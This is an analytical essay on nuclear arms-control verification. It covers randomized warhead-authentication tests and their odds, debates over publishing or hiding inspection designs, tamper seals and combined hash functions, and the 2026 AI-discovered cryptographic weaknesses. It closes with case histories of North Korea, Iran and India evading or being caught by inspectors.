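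Real measurements are also sometimes wrong. If a mismatched object still passes 10% of the time, a host that presents ten objects, including the reference, escapes detection with probability 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10, or 19%. Errors also affect honest hosts, because genuine warheads will sometimes fail. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) calculates how often to retest, assuming a basic test that passes 95% of real warheads and 5% of fakes. The goal was to reject no more than one real warhead in 1,000 and accept no more than one fake in 100. In one simulated run, clearing 100 real warheads took 313 tests, or about three each. If fakes are good enough to pass the basic test half the time, each warhead needs about 18 tests.

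### What the experiments tested

The 2014 results came from computer simulations of neutrons passing through a 19-centimetre ball of nested shells, an object used to calibrate imaging systems for weapons. Physics World reported that the method should reveal whether someone had removed the tungsten from the ball or replaced it with lead.

Two years later, the Princeton team tried it with real neutrons. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues placed seven bubble detectors behind a "reference warhead" made of two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, then tested an identical arrangement and four altered ones. The identical arrangement gave a flat result. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced deviations far too large to be chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3%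 of the time, so the inspector might need to repeat the test. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and compared every arrangement with negatives made for the reference. The experiment therefore tested whether the measurement works, while the 1/2 and the 1/26 come from the mathematics of the random pairing.

Fast neutrons like these pass through a warhead easily but interact in similar ways with different isotopes of the same element. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 90% plutonium-239, with reactor-grade plutonium, which is about 60%. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) used much slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. The host hides the design by keeping a filter of undisclosed composition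 in the beam while the inspector measures first the reference and then the candidate. The test used molybdenum and tungsten in place of the two plutonium isotopes, and detected objects with the wrong mixture after about five minutes of measurement each. But conventional explosive blocks most slow neutrons, so the host would first have to take the warhead apart and present only its plutonium core.

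*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to uranium. The team built a counter from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, with no microchips, that reports only how many neutrons arrive in two agreed time windows. It distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations. These are opposite extremes of enrichment, and the team has not yet tested the counter on objects of the wrong shape.

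Kowitt and colleagues also suggest using random choice to protect the host from rigged instruments. The inspector supplies n copies, the host randomly picks all but two to destroy and examine, and the inspection uses the remaining pair. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. But if a single rigged copy is enough to smuggle out secrets, an inspector who knows the procedure will rig only one, which survives with probability 2/n, or one in five for ten copies.

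### What the odds depend on

Two significantly different objects can produce the same radiograph from a single direction, although the calculation assumes they cannot. Engel and Danagoulian built a rectangular block that looked just like their cylindrical reference when viewed head-on, and the fraud became obvious only when they turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees. They propose choosing the angles at random during the inspection, so that the host cannot design a fake to suit them. The angles are then a second random secret, and the host must seal the objects before it learns them, just as it must hand over the detectors before it learns the pairing. Engel and Danagoulian leave to future research a systematic proof that no combination of other elements could imitate uranium or plutonium.

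The reference also has to be a real warhead. A group at Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that all the items a host has ever declared could be identical because they are all empty containers. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, saw no solution except to authenticate the reference by some other means and then guard it between inspections. Engel and Danagoulian would have inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and take a randomly selected weapon as the reference. To defeat this, a host would have to keep fakes on its own missiles. Putting fakes on one missile in ten would weaken its deterrent and give it only a one in ten chance that the inspectors chose a fake.

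*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to use the reference warhead only once, so that it doesn't have to be guarded for years. The host records the warhead's radiation signature on a secret punched card. An electronic reader computes a hash from the card, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal them. The inspectors check the card once against the reference, and at later inspections they need only confirm that the hash is the same. The drawback is that an electronic device again handles secret data, so both sides have to trust an information barrier.

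Finally, the host must not be able to predict the inspector's choice. A cheating host that can predict it will pass every round, so its chance of passing all n rounds is 1 instead of 2⁻ⁿ. The same applies to sampling. The IAEA manual tells inspectors how to draw a sample with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. A host that knows the table and the starting line, or the program and its starting number, can produce the same list. The inspector therefore has to choose a new starting point in private each time.

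Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the most valuable parts of the scheme, and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector. They were less happy with failed tests, because a mismatch leaves part of the negative visible and may expose the design of the real warhead. That risk discourages cheating, but an honest host that places a warhead slightly out of line could expose its secrets in the same way. Asking to see the equipment reject a fake, a normal way of checking that it works, carries the same risk. Mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would hide where the differences were, though perhaps not everything about them. Each measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, so Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object.

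### Warheads the host never declares

Both methods begin with a list that the host supplies. The inspector draws containers from declared stock and compares warheads that the host chooses to present. If the host has declared 1,000 warheads and keeps another 50 in a secret tunnel, the inspector could examine all 1,000 with a perfect instrument and would still not find the other 50.

The warhead comparison does help against one way of hiding weapons. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes the danger that a host dismantles a mock object and keeps the actual warhead at a secret location. If the host has already declared the warhead, it needs a mock object to stand in for it, and the comparison is likely to expose the mock object. The comparison doesn't help if the host never declared the warhead, because the host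 then has nothing to replace.

Existing treaties give inspectors little to check such a declaration against. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, counted only deployed strategic warheads. Kowitt and colleagues note that it neither limited nor counted tactical, retired or stored warheads, and that no state has yet verified the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party.

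Sampling the whole country instead of the host's list would work poorly, even if the inspector had the right to go anywhere. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings large enough to hold a secret store, and one of them does (d = 1). By the formula, the inspector would have to visit 9,500 buildings for a 95% chance of finding it. If a satellite photograph or an informant narrows the list to 20, 19 visits give the same chance.

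## Does publishing a design make it sounder?

An inspector who has to show the host how the equipment works could also publish the design. Many computer security specialists would recommend this because they believe a published design becomes safer than a secret one. They expect people with the right skills to examine the design and find its flaws, and the designers to repair those flaws before an opponent exploits them. Each of these expectations has failed at times. Hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Weaknesses in internet cryptography went unnoticed through decades of public study. Few people wanted better seals for nuclear equipment, even after researchers had defeated the existing ones.

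Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the classic version of Kerckhoffs's principle for computer protection mechanisms, the open-design rule. If only the keys or passwords are secret, reviewers can study a mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. This would be useful in a treaty with many members, because a state with no inspectors of its own could still have its scientists check how the inspectorate reaches its results. But publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone will study it.

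### Attackers can read the design too

Publishing a design also helps people who want to break it. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Ross Anderson argues that under certain conditions publication helps attackers and defenders equally. He first presented this result in 2002 in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

His model comes from software testing. A large program has many flaws. Some turn up within minutes and others only after years. Testers find and remove the common ones first, so each further hour of testing achieves less. If flaw i turns up at rate Eᵢ, it remains undetected after t hours with probability e^(−Eᵢt). The total risk of failure from all the remaining flaws falls much more slowly, roughly as K/t, where K depends on the program's initial quality. As a rule of thumb, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for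 10,000 hours between failures.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find, the top of the range Anderson cites for mature software. If the testers also work without the code, 10,000 hours of testing removes only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the code would then need about 2,000 hours to find the next flaw, and an attacker without it would need about 10,000. The attacker would also need about 10,000 hours if both sides had had the code from the start.

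The same arithmetic gives a different result when only one side has the design. If the testers have it and the attacker doesn't, the attacker needs 50,000 hours. A secret design that capable insiders have examined thoroughly is therefore the hardest to break, for as long as it stays secret. If the attacker has the design and the testers don't, 2,000 hours are enough. Inspectors who hide a design from outside experts may end up closer to this case than they intended, because the host usually insists on seeing the design, and secrecy then hinders only the experts who might have helped find flaws. The inspectorate's own engineers can also test the design, but there may not be many of them.

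Anderson's result assumes that the flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each flaw as soon as it turns up. He gives several examples where these assumptions fail. In one, the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for many years, and some of the manuals were available online, but few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention because almost nobody had a reason to. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

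Anderson also notes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than rivals or ambitious students. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they worked hard to break the encryption. Few students will have as strong a reason to look for flaws in the published design of a neutron counter.

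Even motivated examiners may not reduce the number of remaining flaws by much. Anderson cites a study of bug databases by Rescorla, who found that discovering vulnerabilities reduced the number left very slowly, if at all. Repairs can be slow as well. IBM reportedly fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users complained about them, and customers often delay installing a repair because they fear it will break something else.

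Attackers also read these reports. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more of their potential targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. The paper studies the publication of flaws, not designs. Its findings suggest that an examiner who finds a flaw in inspection equipment should first tell the people who can repair it, though in a treaty the host may demand to be told at the same time.

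### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain how soldiers, who generally believe in secrecy, and cryptographers, who distrust it, might both be right. Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, asks the reader to imagine a leaf-covered pit in a path. The first trespasser will probably fall in. Anyone who escapes or sees it happen will walk around the pit next time and can tell others where it is. So hiding works best when the attacker gets one attempt, learns little from it and can't pass on the lesson. It works badly for mass-market software, which attackers all over the world can probe thousands of times with little effort while sharing what they learn.

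The owner of the path could also fill in the old pits between attacks and dig new ones in unpredictable places. Even a perfect map from the last attack would then be useless. The pits' locations would serve as a key, so the owner could publicly admit that there are pits.

In a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that attackers don't always have such access, for example when the program runs on someone else's system. Inspection equipment can be in either situation. A host that gets hold of a few seals can practise on them in private for years, and the inspector never hears about the failed attempts, so hiding the seal's design gives little protection. The host has far fewer chances to learn about a measurement that visiting inspectors make once a year with an instrument they take home.

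Swire makes an exception for hidden cameras, because an intruder can walk past one repeatedly without discovering it. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, he described surveillance as the one clear area where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) bases the choice on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. An army can send a repair to its own units privately and order them to use it, so publication mostly helps the enemy. The maker of a popular program can't tell all its users without also telling the attackers, so it loses less by telling everyone. An inspectorate is more like the army in this respect, because it knows who its inspectors are and can send them a repair without publishing anything. It can still gain a better design from publication if outsiders take the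 trouble to look.

### Seals that few people wanted to improve

A tamper-indicating seal on a container or instrument cabinet is meant to show whether anyone has opened it. Johnston and colleagues reported in 2007 that their vulnerability assessment team, formerly at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had studied hundreds of different seals over 15 years. The team defeated all of them quickly, with simple tools and supplies that almost anyone can get, and none required a sophisticated attacker. The seals included both passive and electronic ones used for nuclear safeguards.

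Most of these defeats had a practical countermeasure, usually installing and inspecting the seals differently after hands-on training in the particular seal's weaknesses. Most security programs, including nuclear safeguards, were unwilling to spend the time and money on this.

The team also proposed a better kind of seal. A conventional seal records tampering, whereas this one stores a short secret, typically one or two bytes, when the inspectors attach it and erases the secret as soon as it detects tampering. If the secret is still there when the inspectors return, nobody has opened the container. A host that knows the whole design and builds a perfect copy still has to guess the secret, with odds of one in 256 for one byte and one in 65,536 for two. The design almost exactly meets Kerckhoffs's requirement, provided that the seal erases the secret before an intruder can read it. Johnston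 and colleagues did not think even these seals could offer an absolute guarantee.

They found "relatively little serious interest in any quarter" in better seals. They were promoting their own invention and describing their own experience rather than a survey, so the neglect may have been less widespread than it seemed to them. But if they are right, 15 years of expert examination identified many flaws and remedies but led to few repairs. That can leave an inspector worse off than before, because the host can read the research too.

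### Two hash functions for two suspicious states

Two states may also want a published design because neither will rely on something the other could have rigged. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way for the United States and Russia to exchange data about individual warheads, including the short-range ones that past treaties left out. Perry and Zhukov have published all of the code.

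Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner writes a record of the time, place, operation and other details. The owner sends the other state a hash of the record and a mathematical proof that the record obeys the treaty's rules. The hash reveals nothing at this stage, partly because the owner mixes a secret random value into each detail before hashing it. Otherwise the other state could find the location by trying every base on a list. At agreed intervals, the other state can ask to see certain details, such as the location, and check them against the hash it already has.

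This works only if the owner cannot prepare two records with the same hash. An American official who could do that might write one record placing a warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas and another placing it somewhere forbidden, then reveal whichever was convenient. Cryptographers call a hash function collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

The American government has standardised a hash function called SHA-256, and Russia has its own standards, known as GOST. Each government worries that the other's standard contains a hidden weakness. Perry and Zhukov therefore compute both hashes and join them end to end:

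H(x) = H_US(x) || H_RU(x)

Two records have the same combined hash only if both functions give them the same hash. If American agencies secretly knew how to make two records match under SHA-256, the Russian half of the hash would still differ, and Russia would notice the switch. The same is true the other way round, so each state needs to trust only the function it chose, and the negotiators don't have to settle whose standard is better.

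Combining the two hash functions prevents a state from changing its records, but it doesn't add any protection against leaks. The other state receives both halves, so if one function revealed something about the data, the other could not hide it. The combination also doesn't cover the proofs that the records obey the rules. Those proofs use Groth16, which relies on a different kind of mathematics, elliptic curves, and has no backup. A discovery that applied to both hash functions would also defeat the combination.

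Perry and Zhukov chose an older Russian function partly because reference code was available, and they say a newer version could easily replace it. The institutions they list as advisers are American, including the State Department and the national laboratories. Russian experts would have a stronger motive to find a flaw, and because the code is published, they can at least look for one.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

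Few designs have had as much public scrutiny as the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics "and have always existed". The companies told the United States government before the announcement, in which they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics.

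Britain had already confirmed the discovery two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected, only that they were in use. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

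That is little comfort to an arms inspector, whose opponent is a state. Public scrutiny tests a design against what the public knows, and the host state may know more. Johnston and colleagues had warned that ciphers once considered secure by experts had been broken, sometimes surprisingly easily. A host may now have an unreleased AI model as well as its own mathematicians. In this case, one government learned of the weaknesses before almost everyone else. Suppose the United States had been the host under a treaty whose sensors signed their data with one of the affected algorithms. It might have known how to forge readings while the inspectors still trusted the signatures.

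The warhead proposal could have a similar problem. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who attended a briefing and advised people to assume that the threat covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This advice may be overcautious, but if the threat does cover the curves in Groth16, a state might be able to forge proofs that its records obey the treaty, although it still could not change a record after sending the hash.

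Secrecy would not have removed the weaknesses, and a secret algorithm might well have relied on the same mathematics. Swire conceded in 2001 that secrecy would become more important if mathematicians learned to factor very large numbers, because no fundamentally strong algorithm would then be available. Alternative algorithms exist in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

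Public examination also succeeded in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a published signature scheme that no production system depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), notes that anyone can confirm this attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A subtler result on the cipher AES still needs human experts to check it. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is now choosing new standards.

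Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold their methods makes sense under Swire's model, because publishing them would help attackers a great deal and defenders already know that they need to switch. Knodel (2026) likewise argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But outsiders can't check the findings and have to take the word of two companies and two governments. Withholding a method also doesn't stop others from finding it. The companies cite *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), in which Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, warns that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

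Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the episode showed readiness should be measured by the ability to change algorithms rather than by faith in any one of them. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also urges organisations to keep pace with faster developments in cryptography. This is harder for an inspector than for a website. A sensor sealed in concrete on foreign soil needs to recognise a genuine update, and if it relies on the weakened signature algorithm to do so, the host may be able to forge one. The host would also want to certify the new software before allowing it in. Designers could avoid some of these problems by giving the sensor two signature schemes based on different mathematics from the start, and requiring both signatures on every message and update.

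Publishing a design allows outsiders to examine it but does not ensure that they will. The inspectorate also has to pay hostile examiners, give them real equipment to attack, and set aside money for repairs before it knows which repairs will be needed. Even then, it can only say how well the design holds up against a host that knows what the examiners know.

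## What have undisclosed techniques caught, and how long did they stay useful?

Inspectors sometimes know more than the host expects. The public record covers four relevant episodes well enough to compare what the host didn't know, what the other side found, how the host found out and what it did next.

### Dating plutonium dust in North Korea

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb.

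The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. When the inspectors asked for some highly radioactive waste that the plant wasn't equipped to sample, the plant's technicians improvised a way to reach it. North Korean officials said that some of the technicians received excessive doses of radiation as a result.

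*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded for the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, includes IAEA officials' memories of the case. North Korea allowed the wiping voluntarily, two years before it became obligatory. One official says of the North Koreans, "They didn't know how powerful it was." Another recalls that the IAEA's abilities had grown suddenly because of its work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and that there had been no time to report what the new techniques could do.

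A wipe can date a separation because plutonium slowly turns into another element. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so fresh plutonium contains almost none, and the americium then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is

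t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where λ is ln 2 / 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. (The americium also decays, but too slowly to matter over a few years.) R is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. It is the same in a speck as in a gram, so a host that cleans away most of the dust doesn't change the date.

However, mixed dust can give the wrong date. If inspectors in 1992 had measured equal amounts from 1989 and 1991 together, they would have found a ratio of about 10%, which would have pointed to 1990, the year North Korea had declared. Inspectors therefore need separate measurements from several places. According to Albright, the IAEA's results suggested distinct separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

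Americium shows only when someone last purified the plutonium. A plant could purify the same batch again a year later, which would give it a later date without producing any more plutonium. The IAEA could test this explanation by comparing the plutonium isotopes in the purified plutonium with those in the waste. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer builds up a larger share of plutonium-240, and chemical processing can't change that share, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. They didn't, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel rods as well.

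The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the plutonium and waste were inconsistent with a single campaign, but that the undeclared amount might be grams or kilograms. Extra fuel from a small research reactor supplied by Russia would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from the larger reactor at Yongbyon could have yielded several kilograms. North Korea answered that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the ones from the glove boxes.

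Little of the method was secret. North Korean staff could watch the inspectors wiping surfaces, and the decay of plutonium-241 was textbook physics. The IAEA's own magazine had published an article in January 1992 about the analysis of samples from Iraq. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, draws on that article to list what inspectors collected there, including smears, soil and vegetation, and what laboratories looked for, including uranium and plutonium isotopes.

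North Korea seems to have underestimated how small a trace the laboratories needed and how much they could learn from it. So the secret was mostly the detection threshold rather than the method, although the two are hard to separate when a more sensitive instrument can answer a new kind of question. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, agrees that North Korea did not expect the more advanced techniques, and adds that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancies.

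North Korea had prepared for other kinds of scrutiny. Albright's 1994 article cites an American official who said that it had camouflaged two suspected waste sites shortly before inspections began. At one, earth and landscaping covered a concrete structure of a type used to store nuclear waste. At the other, earth piled against a two-storey building hid the lower floor, so inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw only one storey. But American satellites had photographed both sites before the work, and the United States gave the pictures to the IAEA. Since North Korea went to this much trouble to hide buildings, it probably would have done something about the glove boxes if it had known what their dust could reveal.

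North Korea learned about the technique from the IAEA, which could not use the results without disclosing them. Discrepancies began to emerge in July 1992, and the IAEA asked for records and explanations. By 1 December it had told North Korea's atomic energy minister about its concerns in detail, so the surprise lasted about six months from the first samples.

North Korea then refused to let inspectors into the two waste sites, partly because the IAEA had used information from another state. In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the decision in June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that inspectors who came in August could do only part of their work.

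The best remaining evidence was inside the larger reactor. North Korea said that almost all the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986, and the IAEA could have checked this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor and refused to let the inspectors choose any rods. It offered them rods from the storage pond instead, but nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been. Albright describes round-the-clock work and a new unloading machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about. By 2 June the inspectors had lost the chance to select the rods they needed. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the hasty, unstructured unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history.

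North Korea may have had other reasons to hurry, but after 1992 it almost certainly knew what a laboratory might learn from the rods. The dust had shown that its declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing, and at the end of 1995 the IAEA still didn't know the amount.

### Uranium particles in a renovated workshop

Iran had far less reason to be surprised by the same technique eleven years later, because the IAEA had tested it in eleven countries in the mid-1990s and then made it part of ordinary safeguards. A 2002 article in the IAEA's magazine reported that inspectors took several hundred environmental samples a year. It emphasised how much they could learn from a cotton cloth ten centimetres square.

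In February 2003 Iran admitted that a workshop in Tehran, owned by the Kalaye Electric Company, had made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It denied having tested centrifuges with nuclear material there or anywhere else. Inspectors first visited in March, but in June the IAEA (2003) was still calling on Iran to let them take samples, which they did in August. The Arms Control Association reported that the IAEA had by then noted "considerable modification" of the site, which could make the samples less accurate.

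The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), its officials discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. Five weeks later, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas imported in 1991. Iranian officials had earlier said that this gas had escaped through leaking valves. In August, Iran had similarly admitted to uranium conversion experiments after the IAEA analysed waste and found a compound that Iran had denied making.

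By November 2003, the particles had made Iran's earlier story very hard to maintain, but they did not prove what Iran had confessed to. Iran said that they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. If so, the highly enriched particles came from another country's programme, and Iran may not have known they were there. A host that fully understands a detection method can still be wrong about what its own building contains. The IAEA was still investigating where the particles came from.

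Renovation often fails to hide past work because the laboratory can analyse tiny amounts of uranium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about five million atoms are enough to detect uranium, and about five billion are enough to measure its isotopes. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If work in a building left a million such particles and the host removed 99.99% of them, 100 would remain, and the inspectors might need only one. Stephan Vogt, who heads the laboratory that handles these samples, told the IAEA (2016) that a speck always remains after cleaning a nuclear facility, just as it does after cleaning a kitchen.

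The host can make the search harder. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in a statement (IAEA, 2025) that Iran had tried to sanitize three undeclared locations and that this had impeded the agency's work. Inspectors still found man-made uranium particles at all three when they visited in 2019 and 2020. The technique also worked in Syria. Energy Daily reports that in 2024 the IAEA took samples at three places that may have been connected with Deir Ezzor, the site of a suspected secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. It found many particles of chemically processed uranium at one of the three.

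A host that knows about an inspection method has reason to move its secret work away from the sites inspectors visit. The IAEA believed that environmental sampling would easily have exposed Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s, when Iraq kept secret facilities next to inspected ones. The Office of Technology Assessment objects that Iraq might have separated them if it had known that sampling was coming. This would have made the programme more expensive and difficult, and perhaps easier to find by other means. Publishing the method therefore makes it less effective, even though evading it burdens the host.

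Extreme sensitivity also means that inspectors can pick up particles unrelated to any work at the site. An American scientist apparently carried particles from a laboratory in the United States to several sites in Iraq, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. In one IAEA trial, a stray particle of 30% enriched uranium turned up in the same way, with no link to the site's work. Iran's claim about imported parts was therefore not absurd, and a host that has studied the method can prepare a similar explanation before inspectors arrive. However, the explanation has to fit the isotopes, and inspectors can ask for the equipment that supposedly carried the particles. In Iran, they sampled all the major imported and domestically made components in October 2003.

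### Satellite pictures of an Indian test site

The United States had no right to inspect India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it watched India's nuclear test site at Pokhran by satellite. In late 1995 American analysts saw preparations for an underground test there. India knew the satellites existed, but it knew less about which of its activities they had detected and how the analysts recognised test preparations.

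Clark (2021) describes how the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, asked the Indian government to stop preparing for a test. When the Indians demanded to know why the United States expected one, Wisner showed them satellite images of vehicles and test equipment moving around the site. India suspended its preparations. In Clark's view, the United States had also unintentionally taught India what its satellites could detect.

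India carried out several nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* confirms that American intelligence agencies had no advance knowledge of them. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified American documents, says India had hidden its preparations after learning from 1995 "and other earlier episodes".

India could probably have hidden a test without seeing Wisner's pictures, so they may not have caused the failure. In a report from early 1972, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the State Department warned that a "concerted effort by India to conceal such preparations" might well succeed. India surprised the United States with its first test two years later. *The New York Times* had also reported the 1995 preparations, so India would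 have known that the Americans had detected them even if Wisner had brought no pictures. *The Independent* cited analysts who thought that India had timed its work in 1998 to fall in gaps in satellite coverage. India could have found those gaps by tracking the satellites' orbits.

The Americans were also not looking very hard. The National Security Archive says satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the image analysts responsible for India were on alert when the first clear signs appeared late on Sunday night, before Monday's test. The Nuclear Weapon Archive blames both greater Indian stealth and a decision to cut back on analysing images of Pokhran. That decision is hard to defend, because India's new governing party had openly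 said it wanted nuclear weapons. Shakti Sinha, a former aide to the Indian prime minister, also blames American analysis more than technology, in a book described in the EurAsian Times' *How American CIA Failed To Detect India's Vajpayee-Era Nuclear Test Preparations*.

These explanations could both be true. India's concealment may have shortened the warning time, and the analysts may have lost the rest by not paying attention. In 1995 the United States had time to study the images, send its ambassador and persuade India to stop. In 1998 the clear signs came only hours before the first explosion. The pictures may have helped India shorten the warning by showing it which movements to hide, but they don't explain why the analysts were off guard. Nobody can say how much the pictures contributed without knowing what India would have done if Wisner had told its officials that the United States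 knew about the preparations, but hadn't shown them the pictures.

The disclosure may also have been worth it. India did not test for almost two and a half years after the protest. The National Security Archive credits American pressure for India's retreat in 1995, though its other account says that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons and would not have gone through with a test anyway. If that is right, the United States revealed some of its knowledge for little benefit, but if Rao was close to testing, the pictures helped prevent it, as American officials would have wanted.

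ThePrint raises the possibility that someone inside the Indian government also told the Americans about the 1995 preparations. If so, the satellite images would have helped protect that person by giving India another explanation for how the United States knew.

### Iran and the inspectors' own files

What inspectors already know can surprise a host only while their files stay confidential, and Iran apparently got hold of some of them.

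*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, draws on Iranian nuclear records. Israeli intelligence seized a large archive of them in 2018 and later showed some to the newspaper. According to these records, Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 by what they called "intelligence methods". They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

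According to Ynetnews's summary of the newspaper's account, Iranian intelligence circulated an IAEA report to senior officials on 19 May 2004, three days before an inspection of a nuclear facility at Arak. The report contained satellite images, open-source evidence about Iran's activity at the site and 18 questions that the inspectors planned to ask. Albright, a former inspector, told the newspaper that such leaks let Iran prepare answers that confirmed only what the IAEA already had.

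Israel, Iran's enemy, chose which records to show, and the newspaper said the documents it examined were not public. The IAEA has since made a similar accusation. In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, quoted in NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters report, the agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the IAEA had offered no proof. Grossi told reporters that the matter "dates to a few years ago", so it is unclear whether he meant the documents from 2004 to 2006 or later ones.

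It is difficult to say how much the files helped Iran, because it was already preparing false stories before the date of the earliest report it is known to have obtained. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Anatomy of Iran's Deception and How Iran Benefited*, use the seized archive to trace the history of the Gchine uranium mine, which had belonged to Iran's military nuclear programme. Iranian officials began transferring the mine to the civilian atomic energy organisation in March 2003 and later discussed which contractor would best suit an IAEA inspection. Iran declared the mine civilian in May 2004 and told the IAEA in 2008 that it had always been civilian. The IAEA had doubts but was reluctant to accuse Iran openly of deception.

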